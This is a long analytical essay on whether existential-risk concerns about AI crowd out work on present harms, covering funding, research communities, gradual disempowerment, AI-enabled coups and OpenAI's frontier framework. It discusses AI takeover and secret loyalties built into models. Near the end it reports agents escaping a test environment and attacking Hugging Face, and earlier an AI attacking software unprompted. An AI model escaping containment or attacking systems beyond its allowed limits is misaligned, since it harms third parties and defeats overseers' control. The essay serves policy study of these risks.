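| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm are upward, although only one of those is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which is just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So a few headlines about extinction probably do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

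However, participants could give every danger a nine on the rating scales, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. The first two studies also asked participants to rank the risks and say whether they would support a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's main results cover only the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but do not show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

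The public may be hard to distract in this way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

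### What lawmakers did

If concern about existential risk crowded present harms out of politics, the effect should have appeared in late 2023, soon after existential risk became a prominent subject. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues argue that an international summit naturally takes up global dangers, just as a climate summit gives priority to warming over local air pollution.

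California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk, and within weeks he signed a law on companion chatbots. One kind of law does not seem to have displaced the other, but it is impossible to tell from these decisions how many laws on present harms California would have passed if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

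A British decision gives the distraction argument better support. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It wanted staff to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Ministers were choosing how to use one public body's limited staff. However, they cited national security, not humanity's distant future, as their reason. It is also unclear how much work on bias was lost, because British regulators deal with discrimination too.

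When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had thought so for over a year. He did not think events had borne out the concern, either for individual opinion or for the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since the executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

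### Where the money comes from

Funding for AI safety has grown fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates the wider funding totals.

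| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All 13 funders in the bulletin, added up | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, two of the 13 funders have no figure for 2025, and Coefficient Giving's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also includes AI's effects on young people, which many would call a present harm.

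The main figure for work on present harms comes from the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work on AI in areas such as democracy, education, labour and the arts. In November 2023, ten philanthropies had promised more than $200 million for similar purposes, without setting a timetable. Funding for work on present harms has therefore grown too, but the AI safety funders expect to give roughly 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI will give in an average year. A fuller comparison would include university posts, government research grants and the budgets of civil rights organisations, which pay for much of the work on present harms. Still, within philanthropy, the share going to existential risk has almost certainly risen.

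Organisations working on present harms have not necessarily lost that money. Coefficient Giving's donors have other causes, and the obvious rivals for their money are global health and animal welfare. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) compiles the giving of funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Jacco first thought that AI was reducing the money for global health, but withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied more data. If any work lost funding, it was probably global health work, such as providing malaria nets, rather than work on present harms, such as biased programs that reject people. Even that is doubtful now, since GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces that sum from Coefficient Giving to GiveWell, which finds and funds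 cost-effective ways to save and improve lives.

Funders of work on present harms do not seem to have reduced their support either. In August 2023, at the height of the argument, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years. But foundations can take more than a year to change direction, so grants made that summer are weak evidence about later ones.

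Some safety funders are limited by staff rather than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post, a Coefficient Giving employee writes that a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and that most of this money would usually go unspent without the hire. The author is recruiting, and so has a reason to stress the shortage, but spending money that would otherwise sit unused does not take it from anyone else this year.

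Total funding may also grow. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, interviewed its CEO, Alexander Berger, about a projected wave of giving by people who have become rich from AI. The technology news site TNW traces the projection to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would yield $37 billion annually. However, the new donors have opinions about AI and are unlikely to divide their gifts evenly among the approaches. They would also have made their money from the companies that their grantees examine.

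Little of the funding for AI safety is open to critics of present harms. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme for new organisations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly supports work against existential risk, but it created a separate track for fairness in its main 2026 round. It recommended about $8 million through that track, out of a total of $63 million.

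### Who gets to do the work

People are harder to share than money. A doctoral student who spends three years on how models deceive their overseers cannot spend the same three years studying welfare claimants. If one side offers most of the fellowships and jobs, some researchers who would have been happy to do either kind of work will go there. This is the most plausible way for work on existential risk to take resources from work on present harms, but nobody seems to have measured it by tracking what young researchers wanted to do and what they ended up doing.

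*Studying People to Study AI* gives some indirect evidence from a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17. Its subject is research with human participants, such as experiments and user interviews. One governance researcher said of a conference for both communities that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another researcher had to give up a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. An interviewee who does computational work put the cost of a paper at less than $1,000. This difference in cost favours research without human participants, even if donors have no view about extinction risk.

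In the survey, however, researchers from technical, social, governance and philosophical backgrounds did not differ significantly in how much a lack of money limited their work with human participants. On average, a lack of time limited them more. Most respondents came from that same conference, so the survey probably missed ethics researchers who avoid safety researchers entirely.

### When one concern helps the other

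Swoboda and colleagues think that worry about extinction can increase concern about AI in general, because it makes people consider many ways the technology could go wrong. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment fits this idea, since headlines about existential risk also made participants think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. The later results were too weak to confirm the idea.

The technical work overlaps as well. Safety researchers study what goes on inside a model to detect deception, and an auditor could use the same methods to look for discrimination. Ethics researchers know how to involve affected people in design, which would help anyone deciding whose values a model should follow. Present and future harms may also share causes, in which case some remedies would reduce both.

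But the two kinds of work can interfere with each other. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased and abusive text from training data may be a priority for people concerned with present harms but useless against a system that pursues its own goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for reducing abusive language in models have made them more biased against marginalised groups, so a safeguard can help some people while harming others. They recommend studying how safeguards from the two fields interact and who is harmed when they conflict. A company that assigned the safeguards to separate teams might not notice such a conflict until users complained.

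### Two studies of who talks to whom

This debate now includes evidence that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, kept the papers that contained at least one, and used a language model to discard those that were not mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers. They classed papers with only safety terms as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

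Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, compared with about half if people chose partners without regard to camp. The share is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps lowers each camp's figure but counts only once in the total. For example, 1,000 collaborations would give these percentages if 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them.

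That sum leaves no room for people in both camps, yet Roytburg and Miller count 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed. The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. The 83.1% therefore describes a divide between specialists and gives little information about the half of repeat authors who write about both subjects.

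The labels are also crude. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, although authors often use the words for much the same thing. In a test on papers the researchers sorted by hand, the safety list wrongly matched 41% of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list 56%. The language model then removed many irrelevant papers and agreed closely with human checkers, but whether a paper was labelled safety or ethics still depended on the word lists.

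Roytburg and Miller also report that about 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the camps. Their detailed results give a similar figure for authors, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in most research networks, so we can infer very little about safety and ethics in particular from this concentration.

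The number of co-authorship steps between researchers is better evidence of separation. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. That is lower than for the mixed pairs, so the ethics community may be as divided internally as it is from the safety community.

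Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than co-authorship. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Nineteen had no full text online, which left 3,536. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They used the two scores to sort the papers into four modes.

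| Mode | What researchers do | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's positions alone, or mention them only in passing | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Put both sets of concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Face the disagreements and look for work that serves both fields | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
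| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Each mode has its uses. Researchers who ignore the quarrel can get on with technical work and keep politics out of their grants. Coexistence lets rivals present a united front to regulators, although problems between the fields may go unstudied. Confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, but it can also turn into personal attacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, for example through joint tests or debates with agreed rules, but admit that it could sometimes weaken efforts to govern AI.

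Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores behind their figure of 95.4% disengaged cannot distinguish refusal from having no reason to raise the subject, as in a paper on how noise affects image recognition. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers refer to the other field, though usually briefly.

The scoring is uncertain too. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's. A different judge could noticeably change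 the small categories but probably not the general picture, because so many papers never mention the other field.

Even so, open hostility is rare. Only 32 papers, less than 1%, reject the other field's framing, and most of those are by ethics researchers. Some argue that loss of control would require abilities that current systems lack, and others that talk of future threats obscures present harm. Hostility may well be more common on social media and internet forums, which neither study covers.

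### Lack of contact is not competition

The amount of contact between two groups does not show whether they compete for resources, since people who meet every day may still compete for the same grant. Neither study of the research communities examined funding, so neither can show that safety research grows by taking resources from ethics research. If the two communities do have separate donors, conferences and career paths, that is a reason to doubt that one is using up the other's resources. Separation can still cause problems, because researchers may rediscover what the other field already knows or build safeguards that undermine each other.

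The studies also leave out compliance staff, who rarely write conference papers. The approaches may compete more directly for these employees' time than for researchers' time, because the same few people often handle every requirement. For example, a company lawyer who spends a week documenting tests for dangerous capabilities can't check the hiring software that week.

The distraction argument depends partly on resources being limited, which is clearly true of front pages, parliamentary time and researchers' careers. It is less true of philanthropy, where some funders have more money than they can find staff to give away. The
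 premise that existential risk takes a growing share is well supported for philanthropic money and plausible for official attention since 2023. There is much less support for the premise that this share would otherwise go to present harms. Concern about existential risk does not seem to displace ordinary people's concern about present harms, laws on both subjects have passed together, and the largest safety donors would probably have spent their money on something other than algorithmic fairness. This premise is most credible where one institution has to divide a fixed staff, as ministers did at the AI Security Institute, and where a young researcher has to choose which job to take.

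## Are present power imbalances and long-term catastrophe one problem?

Several writers argue that present harms and future catastrophes have a common cause, whereas people who dispute which work should get money and staff assume they are separate problems. If AI lets companies and governments gain control over people now, the same process may one day leave humanity unable to win that control back. Work on present harms would then also help prevent catastrophe.

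### Four scales instead of two camps

People usually sort concerns about AI into "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers use these words for four different things, each a matter of degree. The table places two familiar concerns on the four scales.

| Scale | Hiring software that underrates some groups | A superintelligent system that escapes control |
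|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Employers already use it | More capable than any system in use |
| Impacts: when do the effects come? | At once for a rejected applicant, over decades if rejections deepen inequality | At some unknown date, and then permanently |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? | Well for some products, less well for the labour market as a whole | Poorly, since it has never happened |
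| Extremity: how bad could it be? | Serious for the people rejected | Death or permanent loss of control for everyone |

The hiring software is "near" on some scales but not on others. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's systems perpetuate could make inequality irreversible. Researchers easily neglect this question because it links a current technology to a distant effect, so neither camp sees it as its own. A concern can also move along a scale. An AI system attacking strangers' software without instructions was a speculative danger in 2020, but it has been a documented event since AISI's test in July 2026.

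Mixing up the scales makes people misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Clearer language would not remove researchers' differences in values, though.

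### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Most accounts of existential catastrophe involve one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk. Her main example is Bostrom's imagined superintelligence that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips, its only goal. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society's institutions until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that no single emission does noticeable damage.

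In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already argued, more modestly, that existing AI is a risk factor for existential catastrophe because it changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens. A risk factor, in Toby Ord's terminology, makes existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as a war between great powers might. An AI race between the United States and China, for example, could lead both countries to neglect safety and make it harder for them to cooperate against other dangers.

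Some invented numbers show how much a risk factor can matter. Suppose a severe shock has a 10% chance of happening in a given decade, and a healthy society would fail to recover from it one time in a hundred. The chance of permanent collapse is then 0.1%. If years of damage to institutions raise the failure rate to one in ten, the chance of collapse rises to 1%, even though the shock is no more likely.

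Kasirzadeh calls her 2040 scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI assistants have filled public debate with personalised propaganda and fabricated evidence. Criminals use networked household devices to attack power grids. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and American and Chinese blocs run separate financial systems.

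Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have left people distrustful and divided. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows clearly how one harm can aggravate another. Distrust, for instance, does the most damage after the power fails. But Kasirzadeh's theory is that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, and the shock in the scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. That would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so readers can't tell how much the earlier harms contributed. A bank failure or a regional blackout would have illustrated her point better.

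Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed by disrupting economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

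Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage, because it encourages regulators to look for early warning signs and critical thresholds. But she doesn't specify where those thresholds are. Until somebody does, every year without a collapse is compatible with her hypothesis, since the damage may still be building up.

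Researchers could test the hypothesis by studying recovery. If harms from AI erode resilience, places that have suffered more of them should take longer to recover from comparable power cuts, bank failures or epidemics. Equally quick recovery would count against the hypothesis, and so would evidence that each crisis led to repairs that made the next one milder. AISI's response to its July incident was a small repair of this kind.

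Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although their resistance only provokes more of it. Jedlička's broader point is that people react to what they expect AI to do, and may organise, strike or fight well before the technology arrives. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but a violent upheaval could itself be the shock that a weakened society fails to survive.

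Accumulative risk gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about some present harms, but not all of them. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications, and someone who takes a power-focused approach would also want to prevent those that don't.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for humanity to lose control without any sudden shock. Their argument, slightly condensed, has five premises:

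1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will be able to replace most of what people contribute.
3. Competition will force companies and governments to make the replacement, and those that refuse will lose to those that don't.
4. Institutions that depend less on people will serve them less well.
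5. Because the institutions influence one another, a failure in one will spread to the others instead of being corrected by them.

If all this is true, people may eventually be unable to control resources or influence what happens to them, and may even struggle to stay alive. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because society as a whole could still move further from what people want.

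The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and the best evidence for that premise comes from "rentier states", whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers, so they have less reason to give citizens a say, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar when governments tax the profits of AI instead of wages. When they wrote, labour's share of American GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that check.

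Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone, would only shift the problem to the state. The state would gain power over citizens because they would depend on it for their income and it would no longer need their taxes.

Neither oil nor dependence always has this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are usually afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still need workers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tried to manage without its people's labour, so the examples on both sides are imperfect.

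Jedlička's objection about resistance also applies here, since people who are losing influence may use what they have left to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion first. They cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. But many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places, which shows that a rich industry can lose. It is unclear whether people would win before they had too little influence left to do so.

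A critic who starts from power would dispute the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they are judging only whether present institutions broadly give people what they want, not whether those institutions are just. That broad judgment overlooks people whom institutions have never much needed, such as refugees without the right to work. The way institutions treat these people is evidence for the theory, because it shows what can happen to people without economic leverage. But their situation also makes "the disempowerment of humanity" a misleading description, since some people would lose a great deal of influence and others never had much.

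Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring how many decisions people still make, requiring human oversight of important ones, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more companies and countries lose by obeying a limit, the more reason they have to get around it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the work downstream of the developer, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, where even perfect model testing by a laboratory could do little.

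### When a few people no longer need helpers

Coup organisers have always needed accomplices, who can refuse to help. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for human accomplices, even in an established democracy.

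They describe three ways it might happen. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the president. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass the army's security checks and act on those loyalties after the army deploys them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy that nobody else could match.

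For any of these plans to work, AI must be able to do the accomplices' jobs, a small group must control it, and the safeguards against that group must fail. Armies would have to automate a great deal first, and officers have good reason to oppose a change that makes them replaceable. Rivals could also defend themselves if their own AI were nearly as good. These obstacles are reasons to think the danger is not immediate, but they could weaken over time. Fear of foreign armies could overcome the officers' reluctance, and a company whose models speed up its own research might pull far ahead of its rivals.

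Anyone who gives AI systems enough force to seize a country also makes it much easier for those systems to keep the country for themselves. A coup that began with a human desire for power could therefore turn into the AI takeover that safety researchers fear.

| | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in control | Perhaps nobody, as institutions follow their own incentives | One person or a small group |
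| What drives it | Competition between companies and between states | Ambition, and control over the best systems |
| Does the AI have to disobey? | No | No, its obedience is what makes the coup possible |
| Possible early signs | People earn less of the national income and make fewer important decisions | Officials automate security forces, or a company hides its best model from outsiders |
| Main remedies | Limits on delegation, new ways for people to exert influence | Rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, access for several independent bodies |

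If alignment research makes a system reliably do what its user wants, the system is less likely to take over by itself but more useful to someone trying to seize power unlawfully. Developers could train their models to refuse unlawful orders, but they would then have to decide how a model should recognise such an order when a president and a court disagree, which would give a company a great deal of constitutional power.

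### A shared cause without a shared remedy

If many companies, countries and public bodies controlled AI instead of a few, a coup would be much harder, because no group could easily get ahead of the rest. However, gradual disempowerment might speed up, because competition drives it and there would be more competitors. Having more developers could also raise the chance that one of them carelessly builds an uncontrollable system. So present imbalances of power are close to being the whole problem in a coup, part of it in gradual disempowerment, and a smaller part of it in an AI takeover.

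The conflict is sharpest over who may have the most powerful models. If a developer keeps a model on its own computers, it can watch for people trying to make weapons and cut off their access. But it also decides who else may use the model and on what terms. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and study the model, and the developer can't take it away. But the developer also can't recall it from people who misuse it, and users can remove its safeguards.

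Open release also disperses less power than it seems to. Running the largest models for many users requires expensive computing equipment, so a cloud-computing company gains more from the same download than a village clinic does. Restricting access also need not leave one company in control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the strongest systems with several independent bodies, so that each can check the others, but not with the public. This seems the best compromise for a model that could help someone design a biological weapon. If a model poses no such danger, it is hard to see why the public should have to rely on a handful of approved institutions.

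Kasirzadeh proposes a different combination. She recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, and for accumulative risks a network of sectoral bodies that share what they notice. In practice, the sectoral bodies would need the power to investigate the central authority, because an authority strong enough to stop any dangerous project would itself be worth capturing.

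There is a similar disagreement about whether to publish test results. Deepak P. objects that President Biden's 2023 executive order told developers to share safety results with the government but not with the public. People worried about discrimination or abuse of power are right that results on those harms need to be published, because injured people cannot complain about what they cannot see. But some results about biological weapons should stay secret, as people worried about that risk argue, because they could show an attacker where to start.

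Preventing a remote catastrophe can also burden people who are alive now. A government that wants to detect secret AI projects or home-made pathogens has a reason to watch laboratories, computers and purchases more closely, and the people whom the police already watch most are likely to bear more than their share of that surveillance. Remedies for gradual disempowerment have drawbacks too. A law that required a doctor to make every medical decision would preserve human influence over medicine, but it could also lengthen the wait for patients who already have trouble getting to a doctor.

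### Agreement without shared foundations

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for people to cooperate even if they never settle how the concerns are connected. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law, where people often support the same rule for different reasons. Their most famous example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such an agreement is appropriate when people seem unable to resolve a disagreement but share an urgent practical problem.

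Stix and Maas also draw on the history of other technologies. In the early 2000s a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers, which the media simplified, arguably reduced their influence. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Three selected cases cannot prove much, but they support the claim that a united group has more influence. They are less useful to people who disagree about what the danger is, because the scientists in the two successful cases broadly agreed about that.

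In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) focus on the quality of the debate and want people to keep the evaluation of a particular risk separate from the politics of risk. Otherwise, they warn, society may manage neither short-term nor long-term risks. They accept that people will continue to disagree about probabilities and impacts.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, is a good test of both proposals because its position fits neither caricature. Writing on its behalf in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas. They object to treating AGI as inevitable, to calculating with probabilities from expert opinion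 polls, and to presenting the result as neutral when it leaves out values that cannot be quantified, such as dignity.

They are close to Kasirzadeh on the facts, since they also describe an accumulative route to catastrophe. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could make it harder for societies to coordinate and could leave them unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because the chain of causes is harder to model.

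Nevertheless, Loi and colleagues say that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate. They argue that if preventing extinction has an enormous expected value, it outweighs any present injustice, so one framework "is designed to override the other". This is a fair criticism of strong longtermism. It applies much less to people who fear a catastrophe within their own lifetimes and don't count future generations in their reasoning. Loi and colleagues themselves accept that future people matter and that forecasting can be useful.

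Sætra and Danaher's distinction helps with part of the dispute. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. That is a good reason to ask who influences legislation, but it is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The distinction helps less with Loi and colleagues' complaint about neutrality, because evaluating the risk includes deciding whether to weigh a violation of rights against a small reduction in the risk of extinction, which is already a political choice.

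Stix and Maas's proposal does better because it doesn't require anyone to give up their theory. AlgorithmWatch and people who fear losing control of highly capable models both want urgent governance of those models. Both could support independent access for auditors or a duty to report serious incidents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly recommend working on shared problems without first trying to unite the two research communities or their philosophies. They found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in papers from both fields.

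But such an agreement covers only what both sides already want. It would not determine how a regulator with ten inspectors should divide them between hiring software and dangerous capabilities, which is where Loi and colleagues expect the longtermists to win. Vague wording may also conceal a disagreement instead of setting it aside. A duty to report incidents has to specify which reports the public may read, which only a regulator may read, and who can challenge a decision to keep one secret. If the agreement only requires developers to be "transparent", everyone can sign it, and the developers will decide what that means.

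## Can binding rules serve concerns about catastrophe and power?

People who fear a catastrophe want a company to stop at a particular point, even when its managers feel confident and a rival is about to release something better. People concerned about power want a welfare office to answer a claimant it would rather ignore. Neither group can count on goodwill, so both have to write requirements, and they face the same problems that compliance already has with checklists and hiring audits.

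Developers wrote most of the detailed rules about catastrophe in their own frontier safety frameworks, and lawmakers later made some of those frameworks compulsory. By contrast, rules that protect people from those with power over them mostly began as law, particularly European law on data protection and employment.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It works alongside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy with two thresholds, High and Critical. In 2026 Astra became the first model to reach Critical, for cyberattacks, which provides a real case for following the rules. The August entries below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and the September entry comes from its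 *Path to Astra*.

| Step | The rule for cyberattacks | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ability | Helping people attack computer systems on a large scale, or attacking them unaided | OpenAI saw signs of it before release |
| Set a threshold | The model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help | On 18 August OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet it |
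| Test | Automated tests, then human experts and outside evaluators for further evidence | On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it |
| Require safeguards | Before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its work, and stronger monitoring and security |
| Decide | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders approve or reject, and a board committee oversees them | The same people decided |

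The tests are less decisive than the table makes them look. Automated tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability, so a low score can help rule the ability out, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. One round of testing also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI therefore sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. It makes a "holistic judgment" both about whether the model has crossed the threshold and about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework contains no figure for acceptable risk.

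It does quantify severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Kasirzadeh fears a slow weakening of institutions, which would be hard to report as severe harm because it doesn't happen in a single incident.

### Pauses, vetoes and revisions

The August pause suggests that a written threshold can change what a company does. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety, and that its own policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached Critical. But OpenAI was also under pressure from an incident in July, when agents running on its experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, although it had made them more urgent.

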